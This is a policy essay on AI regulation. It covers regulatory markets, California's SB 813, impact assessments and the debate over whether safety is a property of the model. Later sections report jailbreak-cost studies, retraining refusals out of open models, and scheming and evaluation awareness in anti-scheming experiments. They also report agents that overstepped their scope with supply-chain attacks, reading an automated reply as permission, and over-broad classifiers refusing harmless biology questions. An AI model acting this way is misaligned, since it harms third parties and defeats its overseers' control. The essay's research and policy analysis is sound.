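A government could also state the result it wants and leave the method to private regulators, as Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield was then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Clark at Anthropic. They think that officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards leave value judgements to people voters can't remove.

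Their system would work in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. It might be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as no unjustified disparate impact in hiring.
2. Private companies apply for licences to regulate, and the government tests whether their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each business in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements, monitor the business and penalise violations.
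4. The government supervises the regulators and keeps them in competition with one another.

In hiring, one private regulator might require paired-CV tests, while another might connect its software to employers' records and check interview rates every week. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among such regulators to produce better tools than a public agency would build. A regulator could also seek licences in several countries, which might suit AI companies that operate worldwide.

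An employer may choose whichever regulator charges least and finds the fewest problems. To counter this, the government can check results among each regulator's clients and withdraw the licence of any regulator that misses the target. That is feasible for interview rates, where thousands of decisions accumulate quickly, but it works badly for rare disasters.

Suppose a private regulator oversees ten developers for three years, and the target is for each developer to have at most a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident per year. If every developer just meets the target, the chance of no accident is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If each runs a 5% risk, the chance is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Three years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the regulator was doing its job. Governments would have to examine its methods instead, which requires expertise that Hadfield and Clark say governments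 lack.

### What California adopted

California considered a version of this idea in SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. In an early draft, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short. One version of the bill, compiled in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. In another version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, a new commission would have set a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard.

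Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A company may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for deciding when to suspend or remove an auditor.

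SB 813 therefore adopts state approval of private experts from the regulatory-markets proposal, but it does not require companies to hire an auditor or have the government set outcomes. The audits it defines examine a company's internal controls and processes rather than what happens to the public. McNerney's office calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. According to CIO Dive, Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

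Both protections against liability are gone. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A careful developer therefore has some reason to pay for an audit, but a court can still find that the developer was careless. The legal presumption would have been a stronger incentive, but it would also have made claims harder for people who already struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

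### What impact assessments leave out

Many AI laws have companies forecast harm themselves. In an impact assessment, a company describes its system, identifies who it might harm, estimates the risks and explains how it will reduce them. Impact assessments are a standard tool of risk regulation, an approach the law professor Margot Kaminski criticised in her 2023 paper *Regulating the Risks of AI*.

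Kaminski argues that risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology and then tries to repair it. Suppose the company with the CV screener estimates that the tool wrongly rejects 2% of the 2.5 million women who apply, or 50,000 people. It adds a human check that halves the number to 25,000, then starts selling the tool. Because of the form, the company has considered how to make the screener safer, but perhaps never whether employers should screen people this way.

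Deciding that 25,000 wrongful rejections are acceptable is also a political choice, though it can look like a technical finding. Kaminski adds that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to quantify. The company can count lost interviews, but it would struggle to measure the humiliation of repeated rejection or the loss of trust among women who stop applying. Such calculations are especially likely to omit people from marginalised groups.

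An assessment usually doesn't compensate anyone either. A woman whom the screener wrongly rejects gets nothing from the document that predicted her rejection. Under tort law she might be able to sue, and the company would also learn from her claim that its forecast was wrong. Kaminski thinks the light risk regulation common in AI lacks this feedback, and that the industry could capture attempts to make it more responsive.

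Legislators can answer parts of this criticism without abandoning assessments. They could require a company to consider not using the system, publish the assessment so that others can challenge its assumptions, and compare the forecast with later results. They could also let injured people sue. Kaminski distinguishes several models of risk regulation, including one based on democratic oversight, which she associates with US environmental law. Her objections apply most strongly where a company writes its own assessment, keeps it private and is not liable to people harmed by risks it misjudged.

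## The case that safety depends on use, not on the model

A company that assesses the impact of its CV screener at least knows what the screener is for. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what people will do with it, and the model may have no access to that information. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on facts outside the model, so the main defences against misuse should be outside it too. They made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and developed it further in a 2025 work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

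### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful attachment or entering a password on a fake website. The email might remind an accountant of an urgent deadline and ask her to click on a link. A real colleague could send exactly the same message. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the fraudster never has to show the model. Fraudsters can also split up the work by asking first for a summary of the accountant's public profile and then for a polite reminder, and combining the results with their own software. They conclude that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all.

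Disinformation raises the same problem. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, so a model that never wrote anything false could still help them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* applies the point to reviews on shopping websites. A customer who wants help reviewing a kettle can type the same request as a spammer who has never seen the kettle.

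The argument is chiefly about misuse, which for Narayanan and Kapoor includes cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks on the model itself. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In the 2025 essay they credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs, making language models commercially viable, and slowing down casual wrongdoers. They also consider trained refusals easy to evade (see the next section), but the argument from context would hold even if refusals were impossible to evade.

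### Filtering a million emails

Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests for persuasive emails, of which 1,000 are for fraud. It installs a filter that catches 90% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest:

frauds stopped = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

legitimate requests blocked = 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

Fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are fraudulent. Honest requests are so much more common that, even with a low error rate, it blocks far more honest users than fraudsters.

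The filter blocks about 56 legitimate requests for each fraud it stops, so it is still worth having if a fraudulent request does at least 56 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. That is quite plausible, because a marketer who is refused may lose only a few minutes, while a fraud victim can lose her savings.

However, the 90% figure assumes that fraudulent requests look different from honest ones. If a fraudster copies a marketer's request word for word, no filter that reads only the request can tell the two apart, however good it is. If every fraudster did this, a filter that blocked 5% of honest requests would block only 5% of fraudulent ones, or 50. To block 90% of the fraudulent requests, or 900, it would also have to block 90% of the honest ones, or 899,100.

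The filter is also less valuable if other defences already work. Suppose email scanners stop 95% of fraudulent messages, whoever wrote them. Without the filter, 50 of the 1,000 frauds get past the scanners, while with it, 100 reach the scanners and 5 get past. The filter therefore prevents 45 more frauds, but it still blocks 49,950 legitimate requests.

| Situation | Additional frauds stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Blocked per fraud stopped |
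|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests look different | 900 | 49,950 | About 56 |
| Fraudsters copy ordinary requests | 50 | 49,950 | 999 |
| Requests look different, but scanners already stop 95% | 45 | 49,950 | 1,110 |

Email scanners make mistakes too, but they have more information. For example, they can check a link against a list of known malicious sites and detect when thousands of people receive the same message.

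### Finding the missing context

A developer can also look at everything an account has done. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than judging each request as it arrives. One request for a deadline reminder reveals almost nothing, but hundreds from one account might show that someone is writing to strangers in the names of 40 different companies.

Weak clues become informative when an analyst can combine them. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster, and an analyst finds ten independent clues in an account, each twice as likely to appear if the account belongs to a fraudster. The clues multiply the initial odds of fraud, 1 to 999, by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes fraud slightly more likely than not. Real clues overlap, so an analyst would need more than ten. But the analyst can also start from a known attack and look for the account that produced the text used in it.

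This kind of review usually comes too late to stop the first emails, although the risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may deter some people. Fraudsters can also spread their requests over many accounts. If they run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no account to review. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that monitoring could make closed models safer than open ones, but in 2024 they found little reliable evidence of how well it worked, because developers published so little about it.

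*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that developers supply the context before the model answers, by verifying facts such as a user's identity or university affiliation, and give some answers only to users with the right credentials. These facts are harder to fake than a reason for a request. The approach suits virology, where relatively few people need the most dangerous information and an institution can vouch for them, but not email, since almost anyone might need to send a reminder and a verified marketer can still commit fraud.

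In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to having the model read a user's personal data to judge their intent. This would violate least privilege, the security principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs, and it would give attackers more private data to steal. The objection is weaker against a less intrusive measure, such as a simple check of someone's employer.

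### When the model is the right place to act

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that safety is *sometimes* a model property. Some measures work best in the model, and others in the product or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them requires a case-by-case comparison, so a general rule for or against acting on the model would be a mistake.

A correction to the 2024 essay supports this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their argument. A reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person in the picture has consented, so the example fits the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but they still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nudes, because users would lose much less than if models refused all emails. A developer can therefore still build a safeguard into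 a model that lacks context, but the safeguard will make more mistakes, and the developer has to decide whether they are worth accepting.

The same filter can perform very differently on another kind of request. Suppose 10,000 people ask for software that locks a stranger's files until the stranger pays, and 9,000 of them intend to use it. With the same error rates, the filter would stop 8,100 of those 9,000 and wrongly block 50 of the other 1,000. Blocking can also be justified when misuse is rare but the harm would be severe. If one answer could help someone start an epidemic, a developer could reasonably block thousands of honest biology questions to prevent it, provided the answer would really have helped.

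Narayanan and Kapoor accept some safeguards in the model, and the reply accepts that many belong elsewhere, so the two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. But Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the *primary* defences against misuse belong downstream. Their argument is convincing for phishing. It is harder to make for rare catastrophes, because a developer may accept many more wrongful refusals to prevent one.

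### Regulating systems or uses

Some critics object to the focus on models for a reason beyond misuse. They take a sociotechnical view, in which safety depends on a technology together with the people, organisations and procedures around it. For example, the robot described earlier needs different controls in a care home than in a factory.

Riggle argues in *Regulate Systems, Not Models* that AI models don't have capabilities. A model is a set of files on a disk, and it can do nothing until someone loads it into a computer and connects it to other programs and devices. Riggle was criticising SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to certify the safety of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill listed the harms it was meant to prevent, including mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. Riggle welcomed the list but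 thought the bill didn't make clear how a property of a model would lead to one of these harms.

An example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay shows that where a model is used matters even when nobody intends harm. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool relied partly on a diagnosis it was supposed to help the doctor make. The test data included this information, but hospitals wouldn't have it when they needed the prediction.

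Riggle is right that a model does nothing by itself, but testing or regulating models can still be useful. If an engineer replaces the model in a hacking program with a weaker one and changes nothing else, the program may no longer find a security flaw. The difference comes from the model, and a developer can measure it with a standard set of tools before anyone builds a product.

Others would regulate what people do with AI and largely leave its development alone. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard compares a model to a web browser or a word processor, whose developer can't prevent every harmful use. If the law made developers liable for such uses, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build general-purpose models. He would regulate high-risk applications in areas like healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.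 a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* makes a similar case on behalf of start-ups. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in lighter rules for developers.

The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews is an example of this approach, because the agency acts against the reviews but not against the companies whose models could write them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulators are right to emphasise use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. But they warn against labelling a whole field such as hiring or insurance "high-risk", because an insurer might use AI to read scanned forms as well as to decide claims. The EU's exemptions for narrow tasks partly address this.

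Rules on use have a more serious gap when an AI causes harm before anyone has a product to use. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports that OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, without any misuse by a customer. A law on high-risk applications would cover this only if it treated the developer's own testing as a use. The article, by a legal scholar, proposes starting from the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy, equality and safety, and then setting duties for all the relevant systems, organisations and people. Lawmakers could therefore base the law on harm without exempting developers.

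### Defences where the harm would land

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for defences outside the model. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it becomes available to others, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Safety training and access controls affect the first two steps. Adaptation means reducing the damage at the later steps without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

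The main example is spear phishing, which targets a particular person or company. In this example, a criminal wants to steal confidential files from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign government.

| Type of adaptation | What it does | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or more costly | Make staff names and contact details harder to find |
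| Defence | Stops the use from causing the initial harm | Warn staff about suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Limits the damage afterwards | Keep some false documents on its servers to mislead the buyer |

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI, not replace them. They expect these controls to become less effective as more organisations can afford to train capable models. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

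Software developers can use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites Google, which added language models to its tools for fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that if AI developers trained models to be useless at finding flaws, defenders would lose this help while determined attackers trained their own models. But once defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write a fix and every organisation that runs the software has to install it, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't.

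Biological defences can work at the point where an attacker needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who is buying them. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that such controls depend much less on how well model safeguards work, or on whether a model's weights are public. But this is true only while the dangerous step requires materials or equipment that somebody controls. An attacker could also avoid the check by finding a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

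Measures like these contribute to resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor, following Marchant and Stevens, define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. If everyone depended on a few approved models, they argue, one flaw could affect every product built on them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Most of the policies they recommend, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful however AI develops. They also favour open model releases, though they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A later section discusses their case against restricting AI as a precaution.

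### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time society has to build these defences an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when a leading model first gains a dangerous ability until that ability is widely available. Few organisations can afford to develop the ability at first, but the cost falls quickly. If it fell tenfold every two years, an ability that cost $100 million to develop would cost $1 million four years later.

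On this view, short delays in releasing models are valuable because they give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare. Tests that reveal which abilities are coming are also valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to provide early warning, since they think people can misuse any model. They want outsiders to lead this work. A developer that built the best possible hacking system around its own model might have to admit that it was releasing something it couldn't make safe, so it has a reason not to look for such dangers.

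Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail. The buffer could be too short, or a new technique could suddenly make existing models much better at hacking. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and think the same downstream defences would also be the main protection against misaligned AI, partly because they consider such a catastrophe much more speculative.

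### How much does a model add?

A safeguard in a model prevents harm only if the model would have made that harm easier. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible, given existing defences. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped develop a framework for assessing marginal risk, reported in their 2024 essay that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but substantial risk by generating intimate images without consent.

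The finding on software flaws needs fresh evidence, because in June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model scored far higher than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as turning flaws into working attacks. The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten successive models each increase a risk by 10% over the one before, together they multiply it by about 2.6.

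Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the idea to biological weapons. They argue that information on creating pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions an attacker would ask a model concern ordinary biology, so ensuring that a model never helped an attacker would require it to refuse all bioengineering questions.

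Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this claim in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many would complete three tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research.

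Only 4 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 with the internet alone (6.6%). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers (separate programs that check for dangerous content) switched off. Participants struggled to get reliable help assembling DNA because the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

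This supports the view that laboratory work is hard and that most novices can't complete it with information alone. But growing cells, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the hard parts, was easier than the researchers expected. It was also where models seemed to help most: 55.3% of participants with only the internet succeeded, compared with 68.8% of those who also had models. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

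The main result is weak evidence that models make no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. Fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks, including two outside the main sequence, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so a substantial benefit and a small disadvantage were both possible.

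The trial also did not test every bottleneck. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so nobody had to get past a DNA supplier's checks. The participants used models from mid-2025, and many were not very skilled at getting good answers from them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that current models could do.

Anthropic was more worried about a newer model and more capable attackers. In its June 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, it said it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treated the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic thought Sonnet 5, which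 is less capable at cyber tasks, would give limited help to people without the necessary skills, but was unsure how much it might speed up experts' work.

These judgements don't contradict the trial, because a well-resourced team is very different from a novice. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. They may already have the laboratory and materials, in which case physical controls would do less to stop them and the model's advice could matter more. This weakens the claim that the main defences should always be downstream. But Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5 is its assessment of its own product, not a measured difference between two groups.

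Anthropic also disputes the claim that attackers could find the same help elsewhere. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its announcement of both models, warned that models of this class could give malicious actors information or advice they couldn't have got from other sources. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safety classifiers that Anthropic deliberately made cautious. These classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, as the argument from context predicts. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi found that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions made the service switch to the older Opus 4.8.

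Whether that caution is worth the burden it puts on honest biologists depends mainly on how much Fable 5 would add to the help an expert can already get from Opus 4.8 and the internet. A trial like Hong and colleagues' could measure this directly if it used trained biologists and current models.

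## How well safety training holds up

Narayanan and Kapoor think trained refusals are easy to evade, a claim researchers can test. Safety training has to hold up when a user attacks it, when someone with the weights retrains the model, and when the model is used in a situation its training didn't cover. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Hostile users

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. In July 2026 the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI compared how well four leading models resisted jailbreaks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers ran the same attacks on each model, using several hundred thousand prompts across areas such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful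 requests in an area, and estimated how much an attacker using their software would have to spend to find one.

Finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every area, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one that worked only for cyber attacks cost $24 for Grok. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, over 240 times as much as for Grok.

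These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also tested only a representative set of attacks, so the two strongest models could still have weaknesses it didn't find.

The comparison is harder to interpret as evidence about safety training, because FAR.AI tested each company's safeguards together. Developers train refusals into the model's weights, but they also add separate protections, such as filters that check requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it replies. The leaderboard's figures don't show how much each contributed, so Claude Fable 5's good result, for example, could be due in large part to its cautious safety classifiers.

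Two developers could get the same result in quite different ways:

| | Harmful requests that get past refusal training | Of those, requests that also get past the filters | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Developer B | 2% | 50% | 1% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that companies should test a model's dangerous capabilities before adding safety measures, and then test whether those measures work. Suppose that, with filters off, 20% of harmful requests would succeed against developer A's model but only 2% against developer B's. Telling these models apart would take a further test, with the safety training in place and the filters off.

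OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to this in 2025, when they tested each other's public models and relaxed the external safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* concluded that reasoning models "hold on to alignment". However, most of the scenarios were deliberately difficult edge cases, the companies weren't trying to compare the models like for like, and both have since released much more capable models.

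Safeguards as a whole have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in December 2025 that it could still bypass every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards in its comparison to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and thinks other developers could copy them. That is good evidence for using several layers, but it doesn't show that refusal training alone would be enough. Attackers can also try another model when one refuses, so one company's good training protects the public less if a competitor's equally capable model costs $58 to break.

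### Retraining an open model

Refusals are part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away, for example by rewarding the answers that the developer penalised. This takes much less data and computing power than the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and only its tendency to refuse has to change. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of further training can weaken or remove refusals.

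A developer's filters and monitoring don't help once a model's weights are released, because they don't come with the weights. A company that keeps the weights may still let customers fine-tune the model, but it can inspect their training examples and test the result before anyone uses it.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Anthropic's training against blackmail lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

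A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its pre-training data. Someone who retrained the model would then have to teach it the missing knowledge as well as make it willing to help. On 26 October 2026, AISI published an assessment of this method in open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Someone who has the missing data may be able to restore the knowledge by training the model on it.

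Protein models learn from biological data, so this result doesn't show how well filtering would work in a language model trained on much of the internet. A safeguard can also be useful even if it isn't permanent. As a hypothetical example, one that raised the cost of retraining a model for a dangerous purpose from $200 to $200,000 would stop many individuals but not a well-funded group.

Developers of open models may not have long to improve these methods. AISI also found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A hacking ability that a company now guards with filters and account checks could therefore appear in about half a year in a model that anyone can retrain. This makes Toner's adaptation buffer, the time society has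 to prepare, quite short.

### Training models not to scheme

Safety training can also fail when nobody is attacking it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Hidden aims are hard to observe, so the researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

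OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes applying the deliberative alignment method discussed earlier to a short, new set of principles. The team trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about these principles before acting. The principles banned covert actions and strategic deception. They also required the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it couldn't comply.

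To find out whether the training carried over to unfamiliar situations, the team used 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, with different methods and for different uses.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
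| Deception in conversations typical of real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows, which cover situations the training hadn't included, show a roughly 30-fold drop. This is strong evidence that the models learned more than how to handle particular examples. But deception in more ordinary conversations fell by only a little over half. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. Rare but serious failures also remained in the scheming tests.

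A lower rate of visible scheming can mean that a model schemes less or that it hides its scheming better. The researchers tried to tell these apart by reading the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works only while that reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI therefore urges developers to preserve this transparency, and warns that the field is unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason in ways people can't follow.

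### When a model recognises a test

The OpenAI and Apollo team edited the models' reasoning to check whether evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affected the results. Covert actions increased when the team removed remarks about being tested and decreased when it added them. Some of the good behaviour in tests may therefore disappear in real use.

The models also became more aware of being tested after the anti-scheming training, so awareness could explain part of the improvement. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive says the team had removed examples showing evaluation awareness from the training data, but awareness rose anyway.

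Test recognition would have to rise a lot to explain the whole drop in o3's covert actions, from 13% to 0.4%. Suppose o3 never recognised a test before the training, always behaved well when it did recognise one, and learned only to recognise tests. After the training, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. That seems unlikely, so the training probably changed some of the model's other dispositions too. But researchers can't rule out the recognition explanation by counting the model's remarks about tests, because it might recognise a test without writing that down.

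The study also found that evaluation awareness can rise without any safety training, as it did during ordinary reinforcement learning focused on capabilities. Later research by OpenAI found that this kind of reasoning had increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models, across a variety of environments. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by leaving out anti-scheming training. They need tests that models can't easily distinguish from real work, and these get harder to build as models improve.

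### Agents that go beyond their instructions

AISI ran a more demanding test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the model difficult hacking challenges with a specified target. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The researchers tested whether Astra would try to reach its target through a supply-chain attack, in this case by attacking open-source software that the target depended on but that was outside the permitted area.

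Souly and colleagues generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so no real person or system was at risk. They also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate safeguards designed to block cyberattacks. Their results therefore come closer to measuring trained behaviour than FAR.AI's.

GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage of an attack, trying to put malicious code into an outside project, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ended at an earlier stage, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

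Unclear instructions explain some of this. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of attacks that reached the last stage fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. Even a rate of 3% would be worrying for an agent with real internet access.

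In the same ten scenarios, without the added sentence, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. It also attacked some targets after concluding that they were out of scope, on the grounds that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route was left.

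Astra also questioned whether its surroundings were real. It found some genuine mistakes in the simulation and imagined others, once claiming that a 64-character code had only 63 characters. Recognising a test made models behave better in the anti-scheming study, but it may have made Astra behave worse, since Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target was simulated. Researchers therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is. Souly and colleagues accept that this awareness may have caused some of the attacks, but point out that Astra was breaking its instructions either way.

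The researchers designed their scenarios to provoke one kind of misconduct, and customers use Astra with the classifiers on, so the 29% figure doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this at work. But such behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents the institute was testing in July 2026, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, also in July 2026.

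OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking of its two models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may behave well in some situations and badly in others. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to explain which evaluations it had built after training, and to warn that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A score of 0% is much more reassuring when the tests don't resemble anything in training.

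OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. This shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model over such a concern, but not whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor or whether OpenAI had become stricter after the summer's incidents.

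### Too weak, or not yet good enough?

One reading of this evidence is that safety training is too weak to be the main defence. People can retrain open models, and leading models sometimes ignore limits they have correctly identified. Souly and colleagues conclude that monitoring and sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed environment) are "increasingly critical". In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability and says it significantly strengthened its protections as a result.

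The other reading is that developers need better training methods and better tests. A short set of principles greatly reduced covert actions in o3, and Kutasov and colleagues got much better results when they trained a model on reasons as well as examples. These methods are recent, and a failure rate measured on one model may be a poor guide to what better training could do for the next.

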